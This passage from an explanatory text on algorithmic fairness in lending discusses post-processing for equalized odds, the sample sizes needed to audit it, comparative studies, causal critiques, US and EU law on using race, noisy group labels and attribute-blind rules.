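The theorems assume that the lender knows the true distribution, but in practice it has only a sample. Woodworth and colleagues point out that no finite sample can guarantee, or even confirm, exactly equal error rates in the population. Exact equality within the sample may be impossible too. If one group contains two repayers and the other three, a fixed rule can accept none, half or all of the repayers in the first group and none, one third, two thirds or all of those in the second, so the rates match only at 0 and 100 percent.

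They therefore ask for a gap of at most α in both the TPR and the FPR, and calculate how large a sample an auditor needs to tell a rule with no gap from one with a gap of α or more. If δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict and P is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome, it is enough to have

n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P).

This comes to about 207,000 people if the gap is 10 percentage points, the chance of error is 5 percent and the rarest combination makes up 5 percent of the population. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

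The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and standard statistical estimates usually need less data. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 500 people from the rarest combination, enough to estimate a rate near 80 percent to within about 3.5 points either way. The formula does show that the required sample size depends on how many people are in that rarest combination. For example, data on a million white applicants won't help estimate the TPR of another group with only 40 repayers in the data.

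Post-processing also has an advantage when samples are small. A flexible family of models contains many candidates, and some will look both accurate and fair on the training data by chance. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, if developers impose the constraint only during training, the gap between groups that remains in the population can grow with the number of candidates. Correcting a yes-or-no prediction for two groups involves choosing only four probabilities, so the result is much less likely to look fair by chance.

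They recommend combining fair training with later correction. The developers split the data, train a model on one half with an approximate fairness constraint, and then correct its predictions using the other half. If training has already reduced the gaps to α, removing them entirely adds at most α to the error rate. The sample needed to keep the final gap small doesn't depend on how complex the model is. The developers can also repeat the correction as new outcomes arrive, without retraining.

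Correction can widen the gap in acceptance rates when that gap is already small. In Narla's tests with Fairlearn's demographic-parity setting, the gap shrank in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and task that began above 20 percentage points, but grew in three of the four that began below 5 points. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if thresholds respond to chance differences in the training data.

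### Eleven thousand models

After 2016, hundreds of papers claimed to improve on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested such claims in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and concluded that many of the comparisons were unfair, because the rival methods often started from a different underlying model and often allowed some gap between the groups' error rates, while post-processing had to remove the gap completely.

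The effect of a small gap can be large. Cruz and Hardt extend the 2016 method to approximate equality with a linear program. Each group gets its own point (FPR, TPR), which must lie in the convex hull of that group's ROC curve, and the points must satisfy

|FPR_a − FPR_b| ≤ r and |TPR_a − TPR_b| ≤ r

for a chosen slack r. With more than two groups, the condition applies to every pair. The program minimizes the overall expected loss. Applied to the coin-flip example, in which group a has the more informative score, it gives these results.

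| Slack r | Group a, FPR / TPR | Group b, FPR / TPR | Error, group a | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% / 70% | 30% / 70% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 points | 25% / 75% | 30% / 70% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| 10 points | 20% / 75% | 30% / 70% | 23.0% | 26.5% |

With 10 points of slack, the lender can use each group's most accurate threshold and needs no random draws. All three rows use the same score. A rival method that left a 5-point gap and got 28 percent of decisions wrong would seem to beat exact post-processing, but it would do worse than post-processing with the same 5 points of slack.

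Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing" to deal with differences between the underlying models. A model trained for fairness still produces a score. To measure how good that score is, they ignore fairness and choose the thresholds for each group that give the most accurate decisions. They can then apply the correction to any model's score and compare methods at the same slack.

The researchers used a medical survey and five large prediction tasks from US census data, on income, employment, health coverage, commuting time and changes of address. They ran each census task once with four racial groups and once with two, which made 11 tasks in all, including the medical one. For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with randomly chosen settings. Some models were ordinary, some used altered training data and some had fairness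 constraints built into training. The researchers picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, corrected it at every level of slack in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 models on separate test data.

In every task, the corrected model matched or beat every rival at every level of slack, within the margin of statistical error. If anything, the design favoured the rivals, because any of the 1,000 could do well on the test data by luck, whereas the researchers had committed to one model beforehand. Hardt had an interest in the outcome because he helped invent the method, but he and Cruz published their code and the results for each model.

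Fairness methods can still be useful. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate score came from a model that used one. For commuting time and employment, the method removed correlations between the features and race before training. For changes of address, a different method tried many weightings of a fairness constraint during training. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by producing more accurate scores. Extra computing time may be one reason, since one of the fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. A lender following Cruz and Hardt's advice would include such models among its candidates, choose the most accurate and then set thresholds for each group.

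Woodworth's counterexamples did not arise in Cruz and Hardt's study. They suggest this is because algorithms such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, probably come close to the Bayes-optimal score on data of this kind. That explanation fits the theory, but they could not check it directly. They tested only five of the many proposed fairness methods, all with usable public code, and used only tabular data, in which each person is a row of recorded facts. The datasets had between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows, so a lender with 2,000 past borrowers has less reason to assume that its score is nearly optimal.

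### Later comparisons

Papers continue to report methods that outperform post-processing. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) adds a penalty during training and tests it on the Adult census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The method reached 83.3 percent accuracy with an equalized-odds gap of 2.3 points, against 80.3 percent and 2.1 points for post-processing. The gaps are nearly equal, so a looser fairness constraint doesn't explain the three-point difference in accuracy, but the underlying models might. The area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for the new method and 0.84 for post-processing. The lower figure could reflect a weaker starting score or the random changes that post-processing made. Applying post-processing to the new method's own score would help settle the question.

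*Where to Intervene?*, the comparison on privacy-protected synthetic records, found the opposite. The protection, called differential privacy, adds noise to limit how much any one real person's data can affect the result. This noise makes the training data less accurate and can widen gaps between groups. The researchers compared three methods that alter the data, two that act during training and three that adjust the predictions. They tested these on four datasets with three learning algorithms and 12 levels of privacy, with 20 repetitions.

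The researchers ranked the methods by their distance from the ideal, a single score that combined accuracy (or a related measure) with the gap in either the TPR or the acceptance rate. The better of two post-processing methods came closer to the ideal than the best data-altering method in 72.8 percent of comparisons, and closer than the best training method in 79.2 percent. The average margins were only 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two post-processing methods were the 2016 method and reject option classification, which changes decisions about people near the threshold, so the win rates are not for the 2016 method alone.

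The researchers plausibly suggest that methods that act earlier must learn a correction from noisy records, while post-processing adjusts whatever useful signal remains in the predictions. Post-processing also had the advantage of using real records to set its corrections. But it still performed better when the researchers replaced these with privacy-protected records, and tuning the training methods more carefully didn't change the ranking. The study used only two groups in each dataset and measured only the TPR half of equalized odds, so it can't show which approach best equalizes both error rates.

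The larger gap in the evidence is for images and text. The optimality theorem applies to any features, including the pixels of a photograph. Whether a neural network's score comes close enough to the Bayes-optimal one is an empirical question that Cruz and Hardt left for future work. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares training methods with a post-processing method on two face-photograph datasets, CelebA and UTKFace, and on tabular data. But it measures fairness by demographic parity, so its rankings may not carry over to equalized odds.

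## Why the method needs the sensitive attribute, and what happens without it

A lender can easily correct a finished score by applying a different rule to each group, but it has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many lenders never record this information, and in some countries the law restricts how they may use it.

### Fitting, deciding and auditing

The lender needs group labels to fit the rule, apply it and audit it. Fitting the rule requires the group, score and outcome of each person in a sample of past applicants. Applying it to a new applicant requires only that person's group and score. Auditing it later requires the group, decision and outcome of the people the lender has judged with it.

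Fitting is the least intrusive of the three. Hardt and colleagues note that it needs only aggregate information, so a lender could do it under differential privacy. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, a statistics office could hold the individual records, add a little noise to each of the eight counts the method needs, and give the lender only those noisy counts.

The noise may do little harm. In the earlier sample of 1,200 applicants, a common privacy setting (Laplace noise with ε = 1) would typically change each count by one or two people. That would move group a's TPR of 60 percent by about 0.3 percentage points, while the sampling error in a group with 360 repayers is about 2.6 points. Noise matters more for a score with many values, which needs many more counts, some of them small.

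No set of counts, however accurate, tells the lender which group the next applicant belongs to.

### Why one threshold gives the groups different error rates

Suppose the lender has fitted nothing and simply applies one threshold t to everybody. Group a then lands at this point on the ROC plot:

C_a(t) = (Pr{R > t | Y = 0, A = a}, Pr{R > t | Y = 1, A = a}).

At threshold t, group b is at the point C_b(t). The two groups' points coincide at every threshold only if the score already satisfies equalized odds. The four-valued score from the first lending example does not satisfy it.

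| Lender accepts | Group a, FPR / TPR | Group b, FPR / TPR |
|---|---|---|
| score 0.9 only | 10% / 60% | 4% / 54% |
| 0.6 and above | 38% / 88% | 12% / 72% |
| 0.3 and above | 73% / 98% | 40% / 90% |

Group a has the higher rates in every row. Drawing the common threshold at random doesn't help, because it only averages the rows, and group a's average rates are still higher. The lender can close the gap only by treating the groups differently or by using the score in some way other than applying a threshold.

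### Two lenders with identical records

Whether it is fair to treat the groups differently depends on why their scores differ, which the records may not show. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier financial-activity and wealth scenarios. They code both the group and the outcome as +1 or −1, with half the population in each group. R\* is an applicant's best possible score, ignoring fairness.

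In the activity scenario, the chance of repaying depends directly on group membership:

Pr{Y = 1 | A = a} = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)),

which is 88 percent in group +1 and 12 percent in group −1. The lender also sees the applicant's financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus noise from a standard bell curve. Activity is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score is R\* = X₂ + A, so it adds a point for members of one group and takes one away from members of the other.

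In the wealth scenario, the lender sees only the group and the applicant's wealth, X₃. Within group a, wealth follows a mixture of two bell curves of width 1. One is centred on a + 1 and has weight 1/(1 + exp(−2a)), and the other is centred on a − 1 and has the remaining weight. Repayment then depends on wealth alone:

Pr{Y = 1 | X₃ = x} = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

The most accurate score is R\* = X₃, which makes no use of the group.

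The best score that satisfies equalized odds is R\* − A in both scenarios. Subtracting A from the activity-based score leaves X₂ and removes the profiling, but subtracting it from the wealth-based score introduces group membership into a score that did not use it.

Suppose two applicants from different groups have the same financial activity, X₂ = 0.5. Their chances of repaying are 95 and 27 percent according to the uncorrected score, but their corrected scores are equal. Two applicants with the same wealth, X₃ = 0.5, one from each group, both have a 73 percent chance of repaying, but their corrected scores are −0.5 for the one in group +1 and 1.5 for the one in group −1. With a threshold of zero, only the applicant from group −1 gets a loan.

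The first step in showing that the records are identical is to compare the distribution of R\* in each group. With the activity data, R\* is A + Y + noise, so its distribution in group a is a mix of two bell curves, one centred on a + 1 for repayers and one on a − 1 for defaulters, weighted by the number of people in each. The other scenario defines wealth to have this same distribution.

Repayment also depends on R\* in the same way in both scenarios. In the activity scenario, the odds of repaying are exp(2a) before the lender looks at X₂. Observing X₂ = x multiplies them by exp(2x), the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at x, which gives exp(2(a + x)), or exp(2R\*). In the wealth scenario, the odds are exp(2X₃), which also equals exp(2R\*). The group, the score and the outcome therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, and so does the corrected score, since the lender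 computes it from R\* and A in the same way.

Any test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes must then return the same verdict on both lenders. The error rates, for instance, are these:

| Rule | Group +1, FPR / TPR | Group −1, FPR / TPR | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R\* > 0 | 50% / 98% | 2% / 50% | 8.0% |
| R\* − A > 0 | 16% / 84% | 16% / 84% | 15.9% |

An auditor who also looked at the features could still not tell which story is true, because both fit a table of all three features in which X₃ always equals X₁ + X₂. Here X₁ is a stand-in for the group, such as the languages spoken at home.

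The one practical difference between the scenarios is that a lender with the activity data can satisfy equalized odds without using anyone's group, by scoring on X₂ alone, while a lender that sees only wealth cannot do so usefully. Repayers in group −1 and defaulters in group +1 have the same distribution of wealth, a bell curve centred on zero, so any rule based on wealth accepts them at the same rate. Under equalized odds, that rate is both the TPR and the FPR for each group, so the decisions are no better than random.

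Hardt and colleagues accept that the correction can amount to a kind of affirmative action, and defend it with their argument about the burden of uncertainty. They also advise against treating their criterion as proof of fairness or unfairness, though it can help identify a concern that someone who knows the field should investigate.

### The causal critique

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, argue that most real cases resemble the wealth scenario. Lenders predict future repayment, so in a causal diagram the features usually come before the outcome. Group membership influences income or credit rating, which influences repayment. Repayment also depends on luck, so knowing that someone repaid doesn't reveal their features. Among people who repaid, the features still differ by group, and so does any score that uses them.

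A model can violate equalized odds even if its only input is independent of race. Baer and colleagues use the example of a loan's interest rate. Suppose a bank assigns high and low rates at random, equally often in both groups. In group a, 90 percent of borrowers repay at the low rate and 70 percent at the high rate. In group b, 70 percent repay at the low rate and 30 percent at the high rate. A model that predicts repayment for low-rate loans only satisfies demographic parity. But its TPR is 56 percent in group a and 70 percent in group b, because the high rate reduces repayment more in group b, so a larger share of that group's repayers had the low rate. Its FPRs are 25 percent in group a and 30 percent in group b.

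They also work out a correction for numerical outcomes. Suppose the outcome in both groups equals a person's credit rating X plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ratings average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 in group a and 2 in group b. The best prediction for anybody is X. To satisfy equalized odds, their formula instead predicts 2X in group a. In group b, it predicts 1.25X plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.87, which makes these predictions as imprecise as those for group a. For two people with a rating of 1, the formula predicts 2 for the one in group a and 1.25, give or take 0.87, for the one in group b.

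Halving every prediction would reduce the average squared error in both groups and still satisfy equalized odds, but the unequal treatment and the random noise would remain.

Equalized odds suits features that are consequences of the outcome. For example, an advertiser who wants to reach programmers might predict who is one from visits to a programming site. Those visits result from being a programmer, whatever a person's gender, so the prediction satisfies equalized odds. Baer and colleagues doubt that such cases are common. They point out that the advertiser would really be predicting clicks, and the same prediction fails the criterion when the outcome is a click.

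They also answer the argument that equalized odds permits the perfect predictor. Repayment depends partly on luck, which nobody can predict, so the best attainable prediction is the true probability of repayment, and equalized odds usually forbids it. They propose "Parity by Signal" instead, which requires that predictions for people with the same true probability not depend on their group.

This is a good reply for the wealth scenario, where the proposal approves the score based on wealth, but it does not address profiling. The true probability takes everything into account, including the group, so R\* also passes in the activity scenario. The proposal is therefore no better than equalized odds at distinguishing the two lenders, and nobody knows the true probabilities anyway. Baer and colleagues' broader advice is easier to accept. They recommend drawing a causal diagram for the case at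 hand and deciding which routes from group to prediction are objectionable. For example, a college might let race influence its predictions through test scores but not through family income.

### The law on using the attribute

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to the method is its use of the attribute to make decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age in any aspect of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Act through rules called Regulation B, which it amended in April 2026. In its background to the amendment, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) distinguishes disparate-treatment claims, which concern treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate-impact claims,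 which concern a neutral policy that harms one group much more than others and has no legitimate rationale.

Separate thresholds by race look like disparate treatment. If a lender accepts a score of 0.3 from group b and refuses the same score from group a, the applicant's race is the only reason for the difference, even if the lender's goal is equal error rates. The coin flip has the same problem, since the lender tosses it for only one group. In US employment law, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly made it unlawful to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race or sex.

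The other two uses of group labels, fitting a rule and checking its results, are easier to defend legally, because a lender that uses the labels only for these purposes applies the same rule to everyone. However, the phrase "any aspect of a credit transaction" is broad, and the Act does not mention fitting models.

The 2026 amendment makes the correction less useful to a lender and no safer. It provides that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The earlier regulation had allowed them for decades, based on congressional reports, and the Supreme Court has accepted such claims in employment and housing but has never ruled on credit. Under the new rule, a lender whose single threshold refuses far more people in one group who would have repaid faces no claim under the Act for the disparity alone, but it may well face one if it uses race to reduce the disparity.

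The amendment also narrows an exception. Regulation B had let for-profit lenders run special purpose credit programs for people who would otherwise probably not get credit, and those programs could require participants to share a trait such as race. The exception would not have covered the full 2016 method, which sometimes refuses people the lender would have accepted, but it could have covered extra loans to the group with the lower TPR. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* says the new rule prohibits or restricts programs that select people by race, sex or religion. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), makes the stronger claim that the rule practically ends such programs at for-profit lenders. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. NCLC reports that a suit in the federal court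 for the District of Columbia seeks to vacate it.

In the European Union, the first obstacle is data protection law. Racial origin, religion and health, but not sex, are among the "special categories" of personal data, which organisations generally may not process without a specific legal ground. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created such a ground, but only for providers of high-risk systems, and only in exceptional cases where they need the data to detect and correct bias.

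A new Article 4a in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this legal ground to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process the data only "exceptionally and where strictly necessary", under the same safeguards as before. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for this extension in January, with a clearly limited scope. The Omnibus was published on July 24, with entry into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main duties for many high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the Omnibus's preamble says the legal ground should be available sooner so that providers can prepare.

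This helps with fitting and auditing. The preamble also mentions correction, but doesn't specify whether that includes reading every applicant's ethnic origin each time a lender makes a decision. Strict necessity could be hard to show if a rule that never reads the attribute would do nearly as well. Permission to hold the data also doesn't allow a lender to treat people differently because of it, which is a matter for anti-discrimination law.

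### Fitting the rule to unreliable labels

Many lenders have only guesses about applicants' race. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether the 2016 method still helps if some of the group labels used to fit it are wrong but the lender knows each person's true group when it decides. This could happen if a lender fits the rule to bought or crowdsourced data and then asks applicants their race.

They prove that the gap in the TPR cannot grow, and nor can the gap in the FPR, if two conditions hold:

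- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the label are unrelated to the model's prediction.
- For each outcome, the share of wrong labels in one group plus the share in the other is at most 100 percent, and neither share is itself 100 percent.

If the shares add up to less than 100 percent, any existing gap shrinks. The second condition is lenient, since labels that are wrong for 40 percent of each group still meet it.

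The table below shows the effect on the sample of 1,200 applicants, where the yes-or-no model starts with a gap of 20 percentage points in both the TPR and the FPR. In each row, a given share of the labels, chosen at random, is wrong, and the lender fits the most accurate equalized-odds rule to those labels. The last column shows the gap if the lender also has only the unreliable labels when making decisions, a case the theorem does not cover.

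| Wrong labels | Gap, true group known at decision | Wrong decisions | Gap, unreliable label used at decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 29.2% | 0 points |
| 10% | 3.7 points | 28.8% | 6.4 points |
| 20% | 7.4 points | 28.4% | 11.6 points |
| 30% | 11.4 points | 27.9% | 15.7 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 27.0% | 20 points |

Wrong group labels mix the groups together, so the gap looks smaller than it is and the lender corrects too little. With 20 percent of labels wrong, a gap of 20 points looks like one of 11.7. At 50 percent, the labels are pure noise, so the groups look identical and the lender leaves the model alone. A smaller correction also reduces accuracy less. In experiments, Awasthi and colleagues found that correcting with noisy labels seldom led to more errors than correcting with true ones, and then only slightly more. They had conjectured that noisy labels would never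 lead to more errors, but they found counterexamples and could prove the conjecture only when all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common.

The last column shows a problem for auditing. Suppose 20 percent of group labels are wrong, and the lender uses the same labels to fit the rule, make decisions and audit them. The audit will show exactly equal error rates, although the true gap is 11.6 points. Detecting that gap would require a sample with reliable group labels.

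Awasthi and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary for their guarantee, and even a moderate breach of the first can make the bias worse. They suggest that guessing race from surnames while predicting creditworthiness from income would plausibly satisfy the first condition. It is less clear that guessing race from addresses would, because an address may reflect income within each group. Suppose a model correctly predicts repayment for 60 of the 100 repayers in each group. If half of group b's 60 live in prosperous districts, and the guess wrongly puts only those 30 in group a, the TPRs appear to be 69 percent in group a and 43 percent in group b. Correcting this apparent gap would create a real one, because the true TPR is 60 percent in both groups.

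They advise against using the method when practitioners expect either condition to fail. If most labels are swapped, the lender corrects the wrong group. Swapping all of them in the sample above would widen both gaps from 20 to 33 points.

### Rules that never read the attribute

A lender that isn't allowed to ask for anyone's group could guess it from the other features and apply the group-specific correction as though the guess were true. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues studied this in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) for demographic parity in regression, where the prediction is a number instead of a yes or no. They conclude that using a guessed attribute generally fails to achieve parity. In their illustration, the predictions for the two groups remained about as far apart as before the correction.

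Suppose a lender's predictions average 60 in group a and 40 in group b. If the lender knew everyone's group, it could equalize the averages by lowering group a's predictions by 10 points and raising group b's by 10. If it has to guess, and guesses correctly for 80 percent of each group, group a's average falls by only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points and group b's rises by 6, leaving a gap of 8. Shifts of 16.7 points would close the gap, but the lender would then move people whose group it guessed wrong by 16.7 points in the wrong direction.

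The best rule uses the uncertainty in the guess instead of ignoring it. For each person, Generali Lince and colleagues calculate the ordinary prediction h and a signed measure of group membership,

d = Pr{A = a | X} / Pr{A = a} − Pr{A = b | X} / Pr{A = b}.

It is positive for people who resemble group a more than the average person does, and negative for those who resemble group b. The method pairs people with opposite signs and, for exact parity, gives both members of a pair the prediction

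(|d₂| × h₁ + |d₁| × h₂) / (|d₁| + |d₂|).

Suppose the groups are of equal size. One person has an 87.5 percent chance of belonging to group a and a prediction of 60, and another has a 37.5 percent chance and a prediction of 40. Their values of d are 1.5 and −0.5, and both receive a new prediction of 45. The first person's prediction changes by 15 points and the second's by only 5, because changing a prediction does more to bring the groups' predictions closer when the person's group is more certain.

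The lender can also settle for approximate parity, and how it measures the remaining gap affects whose predictions change. If it measures how far predictions would have to move, everyone's prediction moves part of the way. If it measures how many people receive unequal predictions, some pairs of people get equal predictions and the others stay as they were. The method matched or beat competing methods on data about law students and about crime in US communities, but it handles only two groups. If the lender has an unreliable label for each person, it can use the label as one more feature, which is safer than assuming the label is correct.

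For yes-or-no decisions, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, set out the best rules with and without the attribute side by side, building on a 2018 result by Menon and Williamson. For demographic parity, with two equally large groups and equally costly mistakes, a lender that cannot read the attribute should accept an applicant if

Pr{Y = 1 | X} − 1/2 − λ × (Pr{A = a | X} − 1/2) > 0,

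where a larger λ means a stronger correction. A lender that knows the group replaces Pr{A = a | X} with 1 for group a and 0 for group b, which gives each group its own threshold. Equal opportunity has a similar pair of rules, in which the correction also grows with the applicant's chance of repaying.

The formula can produce odd decisions when the features contain little information about the group. Suppose the lender in the first example sees only the four-valued score. Exact parity then requires λ to be about 1.49.

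| Score | Share from group a | Left side of the formula | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 0.21 | accept |
| 0.6 | 70% | −0.20 | refuse |
| 0.3 | 45% | −0.13 | refuse |
| 0.1 | 23% | 0 | accept 57% by lot |

The lender refuses people with a 60 percent chance of repaying and lends to more than half of those with a 10 percent chance. Because it doesn't know who is in group b, it uses the score as a proxy. Most people who score 0.1 are in that group, so lending to them raises its acceptance rate with the least loss.

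The lender can satisfy equalized odds in a similar way, by accepting everyone who scores 0.9, nobody who scores 0.6, 47 percent of those who score 0.3 and 28 percent of those who score 0.1. Both groups then have a TPR of 65 percent and an FPR of 34 percent. The next table compares the lowest error rates a lender can reach with this score.

| Requirement | Group known at decision | Score only |
|---|---|---|
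| None | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Equal opportunity | 22.0% | 31.0% |
| Demographic parity | 24.0% | 36.3% |
| Equalized odds | 25.0% | 34.4% |

A real lender has more features and would usually do better than the last column. The more those features reveal about the group, the closer the lender can come to the middle column, and it can match that column if they reveal the group completely. A rule that does not use the attribute as an input therefore works best when it can infer the attribute from other features, which makes it questionable how blind the rule is. The rule also treats people according to the group their records resemble, so someone in group b whose record looks typical of group a gets the treatment meant for group a. A court might regard this as using race by proxy, particularly since the lender needed data on race to build the rule.

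Other methods retrain the model instead of applying a formula. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2016 method's need for the attribute at decision time among the drawbacks that limit its practical use. The paper's algorithm, COMMOD, updates an existing model, and the updated model reads only the ordinary features. It uses adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, while the first is trained to prevent this. COMMOD also penalizes changes to the old decisions and describes the changes it makes in terms of a few understandable concepts, so that experts who approved the old model have less to check again. In tests on standard datasets, it was about as accurate and fair as other methods and changed fewer decisions. Like the formulas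 above, it needs true group labels for the people in its training data.
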